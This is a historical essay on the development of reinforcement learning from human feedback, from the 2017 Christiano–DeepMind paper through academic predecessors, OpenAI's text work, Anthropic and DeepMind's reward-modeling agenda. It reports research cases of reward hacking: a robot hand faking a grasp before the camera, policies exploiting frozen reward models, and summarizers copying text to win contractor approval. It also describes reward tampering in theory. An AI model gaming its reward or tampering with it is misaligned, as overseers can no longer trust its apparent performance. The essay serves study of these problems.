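However large the gap, the second figure never goes above 95 percent.

The reward model's penalty for each answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.34 if the person picks A and 1.23 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of these penalties. If a person carelessly picks the worse clip at a gap of 10, the penalty is about 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the allowance for random answers, so a single mistake affects training much less.

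The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the basic formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

### What the system learned to do

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each has a real score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to check its performance.

For most of the robot tasks, contractors answered 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, or 35 minutes to an hour in total. The resulting policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the real score. The researchers also replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the clip with the higher real score. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the score itself, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before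 a reward.

The researchers told the contractors how to compare the robots' behavior. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to favor movement to the right and use height to break ties. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they were to favor standing upright, and this rule worked better than the similar bonus in the real score. So the contractors were mostly applying the researchers' description of a goal, which is easier than forming their own view.

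Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, which took about five hours. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so they saw 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55 percent. The method was also tested with answers from a program that judged clips by the game score. With 3,300 of these answers, the policy matched or nearly matched ordinary training on the score in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never caught up. The contractors' answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. They worked better on the racing game Enduro, where a car that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone. The contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking, and the policy beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

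On Qbert, the policy that learned from people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were harsher in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, where they wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. This seems too strong for Breakout, where the policy scored 20, or 50 with enough of the program's answers.

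The researchers also taught behaviors that no existing score rewards. Besides the backflip, they got a simulated cheetah to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro to stay level with the other cars with 1,300. Leike and colleagues mentioned the backflip as something the system could learn from a non-expert, but the researchers say in the 2017 paper that they judged these behaviors themselves. Another reason for caution is that each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the results with the program's answers average three or five.

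Two failures showed how a policy can exploit the reward model. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had not been trained on comparisons of such volleys, so its rewards for them were guesses. In the other failure, which OpenAI reported in its announcement, a robot hand that should have grasped an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

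In a footnote to the preprint, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Human judgment had become about as cheap as the computing, so making it much cheaper would no longer save much. These may be the paper's most useful numbers for the skeptics, because they gave anyone who thought human evaluations were too expensive a specific price to dispute.

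### What university researchers had already done

The 2017 team followed the basic approach of two academic papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors in France. Its way of asking people questions closely followed work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University. The team's own step was to apply these ideas to deep reinforcement learning, meaning reinforcement learning with large neural networks.

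The French group wanted to program swarms of robots. Nobody could write a reward for a single robot in a swarm, because the goal concerned the whole swarm, but an expert could watch the robots and say which attempt was better. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) tested learning from these judgments on one robot in a maze and on two robots interacting. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way to choose the most informative attempt to show the expert next.

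In APRIL, the robot makes one attempt, and the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far. The software sorts the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of typical situations and describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spent in each one. It then estimates a weight for each situation that would explain the expert's rankings. Suppose one situation has a weight of 1 and another a weight of −1. An attempt that splits its time 70 to 30 between them scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that splits it 40 to 60 scores −0.2, so the software predicts that the expert will prefer the first. Shares of time leave out the order of events, so something like a series of backflips would probably be hard to describe this way.

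The problems were small. In one, a car had to get to the top of a hill, and in the other, a program chose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. The experts were also simulated. In the cancer problem, the expert was a rule that preferred whichever treatment left the lowest sum of tumor size and toxicity. On both problems, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to catch up with a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

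Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* addressed the same problem in the same year. In it, an expert compares two short runs that start from the same state. The 2017 paper also used comparisons of short clips, but its clips generally started from different states, which made them harder to compare. Christiano and colleagues point out that Wilson's group never tested its method with real human feedback and assumed a simple form for the reward.

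Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, went further by modeling the user's mistakes. They assumed that a user can err when two attempts are nearly equal in value but never when the difference is large. The 2017 team's method also covers mistakes between clips of very different quality, because it allows for random answers. The 2014 system learned to balance a pole after two comparisons on average, to ride a simulated bicycle after 15, and to cross a grid of 25 cells after 30. It also taught Nao, a physical humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand after 10 to 24 comparisons.

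| Work | Who judged | What they compared | Hardest tasks | Comparisons per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated expert | Short runs from the same state | Pole, bicycle | About 15 to 20 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated expert | Whole attempts | Hill-climbing car, cancer doses | About 15 |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Mostly a simulated user | Whole attempts | Bicycle, small humanoid robot | 2 to 30 |
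| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, the authors, and a program | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Atari games, simulated robots | 700 to 5,500 |

The older methods needed so few comparisons because the researchers gave the software a short description of each attempt, leaving it only a few weights to learn. An Atari reward model works from raw images, four at a time, each 84 by 84 pixels. It has to learn what counts as a ball or an enemy ship as well as what people like, which takes more than a couple of dozen comparisons. Short clips made it practical to collect thousands. The 2017 team estimated that it collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group while using less than 10 times as much human time.

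Another line of university research used ratings. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person rates the agent's behavior as it acts. The software assigns each rating to the agent's last few actions, because people take a moment to react. TAMER also learns a reward function from real people, so the idea of a reward model was at least eight years old in 2017. But Christiano and colleagues note that researchers had applied TAMER only to tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude faster than theirs.

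This history weakens the claim that human feedback would not have existed without OpenAI. It also partly excuses the skeptics of 2016. These papers showed that a simulated expert could teach a program to balance a pole, but they gave no reason to expect that a contractor could teach one to play Pong from the pixels in an afternoon.

But researchers in neighboring subjects were already moving from small problems to large networks. The 2017 paper describes its work as part of a recent trend, and cites papers from 2016 and 2017 that did the same for learning from demonstrations. In one of those, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon trained a policy on a reward that kept changing while the policy learned, and the 2017 team relied on that experience when it chose its reinforcement learning algorithm. The trend wasn't wholly outside OpenAI, though, since Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, co-wrote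 one of the other papers.

### Who else was close in 2017

In January 2017, five months before the preference paper, James MacGlashan and co-authors posted a method that learned from real human trainers, but only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues thought this would be infeasible for Atari, where a policy needs thousands of hours of practice, and too expensive even for the simplest of their own tasks.

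Two more projects appeared in September 2017, three months after the preference paper, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) briefly describes both. Deep TAMER, by Garrett Warnell and co-authors, extended TAMER to tasks with a large amount of input at every step. Zhiyu Lin and co-authors applied deep reinforcement learning with human feedback to three-dimensional game worlds, and improved how such systems handle poor or infrequent feedback.

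| Project | Posted | Use of human feedback | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacGlashan and co-authors | January 2017 | Live, with learning only while a trainer gives feedback | Simpler than Atari |
| Christiano and colleagues | June 2017 | Comparisons of clips, which train a reward model | Atari games, simulated robots |
| Deep TAMER | September 2017 | Trains the policy directly | Large inputs at every step |
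| Lin and co-authors | September 2017 | Feedback combined with deep reinforcement learning | Three-dimensional worlds |

Deep TAMER is the most interesting of these for the counterfactual. One of its authors, Peter Stone, helped create the original TAMER, so it continued a line of research that began six years before OpenAI was founded. Three months is also a short time to read a paper and then start and finish a project of this kind. The idea probably didn't come from OpenAI, although the June announcements could have sped up the work.

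If Deep TAMER was independent, then a deep network that learned a hard task from live human feedback would have arrived by September 2017 at the latest, with or without OpenAI. That is a narrower result than RLHF because, as Ibarz and colleagues explain, Deep TAMER uses the feedback to train the policy directly, without training a reward function. The 2017 paper's reward model could score millions of steps that no person had looked at, and later work on language models adopted this part of the method. No university team in this group had combined comparisons, a large reward model and deep reinforcement learning by the end of 2017, though the June paper may have led some team to drop work on the same combination.

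### Who did the work

The six authors were split evenly between the two laboratories when they did the work. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, were at DeepMind. Sources differ on Brown's affiliation. The preprint gives him a Gmail address and no employer, DeepMind's announcement lists him at OpenAI, and the conference version, from the end of the year, lists him at Google Brain, then a separate AI group inside Google, with a footnote that he did the work while at OpenAI. The simplest reading is that he changed jobs in 2017. Counting by employer at the time of the conference would place four of the six authors at Google's companies and understate OpenAI's share.

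Leike and colleagues announced the paper for DeepMind on June 12, calling it "the first results from our collaboration" on technical AI safety. OpenAI announced it on June 13. It wrote that it had developed the algorithm in collaboration with DeepMind's safety team, and presented the work as typical of what its own safety team does. Both posts describe a continuing partnership, but neither explains who suggested the project.

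In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano places the start of the work at OpenAI and doesn't mention DeepMind when he describes the first project. But he is recounting his own involvement, so he had no particular reason to describe what Leike or Legg contributed.

Some small details in the paper also point toward OpenAI. Christiano is the first author, and the experiments ran on OpenAI Gym, the company's toolkit for reinforcement learning. Contractors' instructions were to "ping @tom on slack" if they ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes, so Brown was apparently looking after the data collection. These details are little evidence of who worked out the reward model or ran the Atari experiments.

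Christiano started full-time in 2017 and the paper was public by June 12, so if the project began when he arrived, six people finished it in less than five and a half months. They needed very few new tools. The Atari test environment dates from 2013 and the robot simulator from 2012. The Atari policies used an algorithm that DeepMind researchers published in 2016, and the robot policies used one that John Schulman and others published in 2015, before OpenAI existed. A skilled team that believed in the idea could have done the same work in a few months at any time from about 2016.

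### The 2018 sequel

In November 2018 the two laboratories published a follow-up on nine Atari games. This time four of the six authors worked at DeepMind: Borja Ibarz, who was first author, Leike, Legg and Tobias Pohlen. Geoffrey Irving and Amodei were at OpenAI.

Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2017 method. A policy that starts by acting at random may never do anything interesting enough for a person to judge, and each comparison conveys very little information. Their policy therefore began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester, then trained on comparisons much as in 2017. DeepMind researchers had already developed the imitation method and collected the recordings for a different project.

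With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. It reached superhuman scores on Pong and Enduro, which pure imitation could not have done. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. They helped most in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are far apart and comparisons alone produced no progress.

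Most of the answers again came from a program with access to the real score. When contractors replaced it, results were better on only one game, BeamRider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. As a result, the policy got stuck repeating the same behavior, because it could keep collecting reward for heading in that direction without getting anywhere.

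The authors also showed the problem behind the endless Pong volleys in a cleaner experiment. They took a reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors, so its predicted score rose while its real score collapsed. When people kept answering questions during training, the authors saw no lasting failure of this kind.

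DeepMind had clearly learned to run the whole system by then. Its team replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm with a very different one and got comparable success. It also dropped the 2017 paper's method of asking about pairs on which several reward models disagreed, because random pairs worked as well and the extra models slowed training. But the team called the 2017 paper the direct predecessor of its work, and used that paper's formula and training scheme. The 17 months between the two papers therefore don't show how long DeepMind would have needed without OpenAI.

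### DeepMind without OpenAI

DeepMind's S, the date on which it would have reached the 2017 result without OpenAI, depends on how the collaboration began, which neither laboratory has described. If DeepMind already planned a similar project and the two teams merged their plans, S might be later in 2017. If Christiano or Amodei proposed the project and DeepMind's researchers joined in, S could be much later. DeepMind may also have dropped a project of its own in favor of the joint one, and that project would not appear in the published record.

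DeepMind had people interested in the problem. Leike had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized each time they observe a reward, much as a system that learns from human judgments has to account for the expense of each one. Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin had co-written another 2016 paper, on learning a reward from scores that people give to whole attempts. Piot and Pietquin were at DeepMind by 2017 and read drafts of the preference paper. DeepMind also had some of the world's best reinforcement learning researchers, and an Atari run cost only about $60, so money was no obstacle.

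Joint authorship shows that by early 2017 DeepMind's safety researchers considered human feedback worth several months of their time, and that one of the company's founders agreed. Without a partner, though, Leike and Legg might have spent the year on some other safety problem. Given how many people at DeepMind were already close to the idea and how short the project was, it seems unlikely that many years would have passed before somebody there tried it on games and simulated robots.

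Without OpenAI, its three authors would also have been working somewhere else. Amodei had come from Google Brain, and Brown was at Google Brain by the end of 2017, so the same collaboration might have taken place between two parts of Google.

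## Who else trained language models on human preferences

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) explains why it is hard to train a translation program on ratings. An Atari player chooses from a small set of moves, but a program that translates a 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000 words chooses from about 10^94 possible sentences, and a person's rating of one gives little information about the rest. The paper came out in July 2017, a month after the human-preferences paper, so the work almost certainly began before the human-preferences paper was published.

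Christiano and Radford also built a text prototype at OpenAI in mid-2017. It used an LSTM, a kind of network that processes text one word at a time and that transformers soon replaced. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gives no model size or number of comparisons for the prototype. OpenAI published its first result on text two years later.

### Ratings of translations and conversations

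Nguyen and his co-authors, at the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research, wanted to use human ratings because they are easy to collect. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one, and Facebook was already asking its users to rate machine translations from one to five stars.

They trained one system to translate German into English and another to translate Chinese into English. Each first learned from nearly 190,000 sentences with correct translations, then practiced on about 165,000 more, receiving only a rating of each attempt. A program produced the ratings by taking BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and distorting it in ways that people do. It rounded scores to a coarse scale, so that 0.34 became 0.4. It could also be consistently harsh, as some non-experts are. It added random error, which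 the researchers fitted to real ratings of 7,200 sentences. The real raters disagreed so much that a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

The translation models still improved, and realistic amounts of error did little harm. But the ratings used in training did not come from people, and there was no reward model because the policy learned directly from each rating.

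Both of these changed in May 2018. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used real people's ratings of translations and trained a model to estimate the ratings. This was a reward model for text, 16 months before OpenAI published one. They paid particular attention to how reliable the ratings were. Reliability was a problem in another 2018 project, in which Kreutzer and other co-authors tried to learn from the ratings that customers of an e-commerce site had left on its translations. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), those ratings were so noisy that the system couldn't learn from them at all.

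Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT trained chatbots for open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They inferred what people liked from a fixed collection of chats between people and chatbots, without asking for ratings. They could choose rewards after the chats were over and draw several different ones from the same collection. They then tested the trained chatbots in live online conversations with people and reported significant improvements over earlier ways of learning from a fixed set of data.

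OpenAI took from Jaques the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. Jaques had used one in 2017 to train a network with rewards based on music theory, and again in the chatbot work. OpenAI's first paper on text credits both. In that paper, the policy trains on

reward-model score − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability),

where the two probabilities are how likely the trained model and the starting model are to write the answer. Suppose training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely. With β at 0.1, the value OpenAI used for news summaries, the penalty is 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69. OpenAI scaled the scores so that their standard deviation was 1, so the answer would have to beat a typical one by about two thirds of a standard deviation to be worth the change.

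### Two papers in September 2019

OpenAI first trained a language model on human preferences in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). Christiano, Amodei, Radford, Brown and Irving were among its eight authors. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They trained it to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize Reddit posts or news articles.

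Contractors from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw four versions at a time and picked the best. The formula from the 2017 paper extends easily to four options. If one scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is

e^1 ÷ (e^1 + e^0 + e^0 + e^0) = 2.72 ÷ 5.72 = 48 percent.

On the style tasks, after training on only 5,000 of these choices, the model produced text that contractors preferred to the original model's in 88 percent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

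For the summaries, OpenAI collected 60,000 human choices, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news. Contractors preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. But they preferred a program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

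Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the contractors were checking for copied text as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. The instructions penalized mistakes but not copying. On the Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time and with the contractors only 46 percent of the time, where random guessing would give 25 percent. The method worked in that the model learned what the contractors picked, but that wasn't what the researchers wanted.

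Earlier the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University had posted *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They also trained a reward model on human judgments of news summaries and used it for reinforcement learning.

Böhm's team trained on ratings that another group had already published. The ratings covered 2,500 summaries, five per article for 500 news articles, and five people had rated each summary. The team used BERT, a text model that Google had already trained, to turn each article and summary into numbers, and trained only a small network on top. They left BERT unchanged because they had so little data and training it would have needed a lot of computing.

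The team tried training the reward model to predict each rating, and to predict which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second method, which used the Bradley-Terry formula as the 2017 paper had, usually worked better. With BERT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. ROUGE, the best-known automatic measure, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, reached at most 0.29.

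The researchers used the reward model to train a system that selects sentences from an article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.27 for the better of two rival systems. A second system selected sentences and passed them to a separate program to rephrase. Its summaries averaged 2.20 when it was trained on the learned reward and 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE, though only three people rated them, on 20 articles.

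| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgments | Ratings of 2,500 summaries, already public | 60,000 best-of-four choices, which OpenAI paid for |
| Reward model | Small network on top of an unchanged BERT | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained further |
| What reinforcement learning changed | A program that selects sentences | GPT-2 itself |
| Result on news | 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 for the better rival | Preferred to human-written summaries 84 percent of the time, mostly by copying |

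Ziegler and colleagues call the Darmstadt paper "concurrent work", and the evidence supports this. The Darmstadt paper cites no OpenAI papers, not even the 2017 one. Gao left Darmstadt in June 2019, so the group had probably done much of the work by then. Gao had also published a related system with Christian Meyer and Iryna Gurevych in 2018. It learned to summarize interactively from people's preferences, and they called it APRIL, the same name as the French robotics method of 2012.

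Someone in the Darmstadt group may have read the 2017 paper, which was well known by then, even though the group's paper doesn't cite it. But the group shared no staff with OpenAI and didn't collaborate with it, and its own line of work explains its paper well enough, so it seems fair to count the paper as an independent effort. If so, by the rule for independent teams, OpenAI made no difference to when someone first trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human judgments.

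The Darmstadt group's result was modest, though, because its reinforcement learning only selected sentences and never trained a language model to write. OpenAI's model could generate any text, but in 2019 it mostly copied sentences too, so the two results looked more alike than the methods were.

### From summaries to instructions

OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), tried to fix the problem with the contractors. The 2019 system had collected judgments while the model was training, which made it hard to notice bad ones in time. The new team collected judgments in large batches, gave the contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The contractors now chose between two summaries of a Reddit post and agreed with the researchers 77 percent of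 the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

The team used 64,832 comparisons to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but with length corrected for, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65 percent of the time.

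The team also measured how much accuracy the reward model gained from more data and more parameters. Each doubling of the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 (three doublings) therefore adds only about 3 points, while going from 160 million parameters to 13 billion (a little over six doublings), the full range they tested, adds about 11. A university that could afford only 8,000 comparisons would have lost much less accuracy than one that had only a small model.

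Some academics were not convinced by the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, which appeared two months later, complained that nobody had evaluated how reliable the preference comparisons in OpenAI's papers were. This is too harsh, since both the 2019 and 2020 papers report how often people agreed. But OpenAI addressed only in a footnote whether comparisons were better than ratings, a question the translation researchers had studied.

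*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which was trained to do whatever a user asked rather than a single task, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there were between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons in total. Many of these overlap heavily because they come from the same person reading the same few answers.

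The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of cases. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

| Date | Work | Largest policy | Human judgments | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2017 | Christiano and Radford's prototype | Not published | Not published | Not promising enough to scale up |
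| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | Good at style, copied its summaries |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | Beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Beat GPT-3 at following instructions 85 percent of the time |

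The first step up in this table changed how OpenAI dealt with its contractors as much as it changed the model. The second relied on paying customers, which no university had. Most of the InstructGPT prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models on its website. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote prompts that looked like instructions, so the contractors had to make some up at the start.

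OpenAI also drew on academic work. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they followed both the Darmstadt paper and OpenAI's own 2019 paper, and they traced their way of training a reward model to older research on ranking search results. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's summarization research was influenced by earlier work with human feedback on dialogue, translation, story writing and several other tasks. Without the university work, OpenAI might also have progressed more slowly.

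### Anthropic's dates

Habryka didn't count Anthropic as a separate RLHF effort because many of its staff had come from OpenAI, and the author lists support him. In 2021, Amanda Askell and her co-authors at Anthropic proposed language assistants for testing alignment methods, and studied how some simple methods worked at different model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues described this work as concurrent with theirs, as Ziegler's team had described the Darmstadt paper, and adopted its standard that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless.

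But Askell is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, with a note that she did the work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Of Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei is an author of OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on text as well as the two with DeepMind, and Brown worked on the 2019 paper and helped train the models for the 2020 one. Anthropic's work was therefore concurrent with InstructGPT but not independent of OpenAI, so it counts as a downstream effort.

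Anthropic's timeline is evidence of how quickly experienced people can rebuild the method. The company started in 2021 and published its own RLHF work by the end of 2022. Its founders didn't have to repeat the failed prototype, the summaries that copied their source text, or the trouble with contractors, which had taken OpenAI about three years to work through. A team without that experience would probably have needed longer, even with access to the published papers.

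### Whether money or ideas set the limit

By September 2019, university researchers had the main ideas. They had trained translation systems on simulated ratings, used a model to estimate real people's ratings, added a penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, and trained a summarizer on a learned reward. Böhm and colleagues suggested applying this last approach to translation, sentence simplification and dialogue. But university researchers had not applied reinforcement learning to a large pretrained language model or paid for tens of thousands of judgments on a task of their choosing.

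It's tempting to put this down to money, and for the Darmstadt group it was partly that, since they left BERT alone for lack of data and computing. The sums were not enormous, however. Stiennon and colleagues spent "thousands of labeler hours" and about 320 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day, to train the 6.7-billion model by reinforcement learning. At an assumed $15 an hour for 5,000 hours and $3 an hour for each processor, this comes to

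5,000 × $15 + 320 × 24 × $3 = $75,000 + $23,040 = about $98,000.

The prices and the number of hours are guesses, and the figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the original training of the language model. A well-funded university group could have afforded this amount, but it could not have trained the language model, which OpenAI's team already had. The team also found that a bigger model helped more than extra comparisons did.

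OpenAI then made the work cheaper for others by releasing code and some of its contractors' preference labels in 2019, and all 64,832 comparisons in 2020. A university group that used this data could skip collecting comparisons, the most tedious part, but its results would depend on OpenAI's work.

Cost can't explain why large companies waited. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final reinforcement learning run for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. A company that had already paid for a model the size of GPT-3 could easily afford that and 40 contractors. Yet according to a commenter on Christiano's post, Google's chatbot LaMDA had been trained without RLHF as of early 2022, even though Google had very large models and many of the best people in the field.

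The companies seem to have lacked a reason to think the work was worth the trouble, and the evidence published before 2020 would not have given them much of one. Customers' ratings had been too noisy to learn from, the Darmstadt gains came from a few dozen articles, and OpenAI's own model had learned to copy sentences from the text it was summarizing. OpenAI kept going after that result, and the people who wanted to continue had taken up the problem because of alignment. A team that only wanted better summaries could reasonably have stopped there and used the first three sentences of each article as its summary.

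## DeepMind's own line, from the 2018 agenda to Sparrow

In November 2018, the month of the second joint paper on Atari games, DeepMind's safety researchers also published a long-term research agenda for human feedback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to train agents, meaning AI systems that take actions, to do what their users intend on tasks much harder than Atari. They warned that the agenda wasn't a plan that would solve alignment if carried out. Five of the six authors worked at DeepMind, and the sixth, David Krueger, was an intern there.

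DeepMind didn't publish a language model trained on human preferences until 2022, more than three years after this agenda. By then the agenda's first author worked at OpenAI, and the researcher who had started OpenAI's larger effort on language models worked at DeepMind. DeepMind's system is therefore weaker evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI than it would be if DeepMind had developed it from the agenda on its own.

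### Learning what to do and learning how

Leike and colleagues split the training of an agent into two problems. A reward model learns what the user wants, and reinforcement learning teaches the agent how to achieve it.

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can tell who won a game, but it is hard to tell which moves won it. Working this out is called credit assignment. With a reward model, the learning algorithm does this and the user only judges the result. If the user had to approve each move, the agent would have trouble becoming much stronger than the user. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, once played a move that no human would have recommended, and that move turned the game around.

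The split also makes faults easier to find. If an agent behaves badly but the reward model gives the behavior a high score, the reward model is wrong. If the score is low, the policy has failed to learn. Researchers can also swap in a better reinforcement learning algorithm and keep the rest of the system.

The agenda depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. Most people manage to work out what others want, and neural networks had already learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues support this with a standard problem in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every town in a network exactly once. If roads connect every pair of 20 towns, there are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips, but checking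 a proposed one means looking at only 20 roads.

Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. But people don't always check. In 2019, OpenAI's contractors found it hard to check summaries, and they seem to have treated copied sentences as a sign of accuracy.

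### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues list five things that could stop the method from working on harder tasks.

| Challenge | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to supply enough judgments |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model meets situations unlike any that people have judged |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a way to score well without doing the task |
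| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to allow even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the agent still fails to learn the behavior |

Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model, as the Atari policies did when trained against a reward model that the researchers had stopped updating. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Players of Super Mario World have found a way to run their own code from inside the game, and in theory an agent could do the same to raise its score. Careful software design might prevent tampering, but the remedy for gaming is a better reward model. Leike and colleagues call reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

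For each challenge they suggest things to try. People can keep giving feedback while the agent trains, or other agents can search for weaknesses in the reward model. An agent that is unsure can ask a person. Researchers can also use existing records of human behavior. The agenda includes a rough price for labeling the 500,000 hours of feature-length films on the Internet Movie Database, assuming ten hours of work for each hour of film at $10 an hour:

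500,000 × 10 × $10 = $50 million.

In 2018, DeepMind's researchers were already considering far more labeling than OpenAI paid for in 2020 or 2022, but they were thinking of labeling films. They recommended that researchers begin with games and simulated worlds, hiding the real score from the agent, as the 2017 team had done. They discussed natural language as a way for users to give instructions and feedback, but didn't propose training a large language model on people's judgments of its text.

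Leike and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Amodei, Christiano, Schulman and others with already discussing several of the challenges, including reward hacking and the difficulty of supervising an agent with little human feedback.

### Recursive reward modeling

Some work is too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. To compare two novels, the user would have to read both. In recursive reward modeling, an agent that people have already trained on an easier task helps with the judging:

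1. The user trains an assistant on jobs that a person can check without help, such as summarizing the plot, checking the spelling and describing how the characters develop.
2. A second agent writes novels. The assistant reports on each one, and the user reads the reports and decides which novel is better.
3. A reward model learns from these decisions, and the novelist trains to score well on it.
4. The novelist, or another agent trained in the same way, can then help the user judge something harder.

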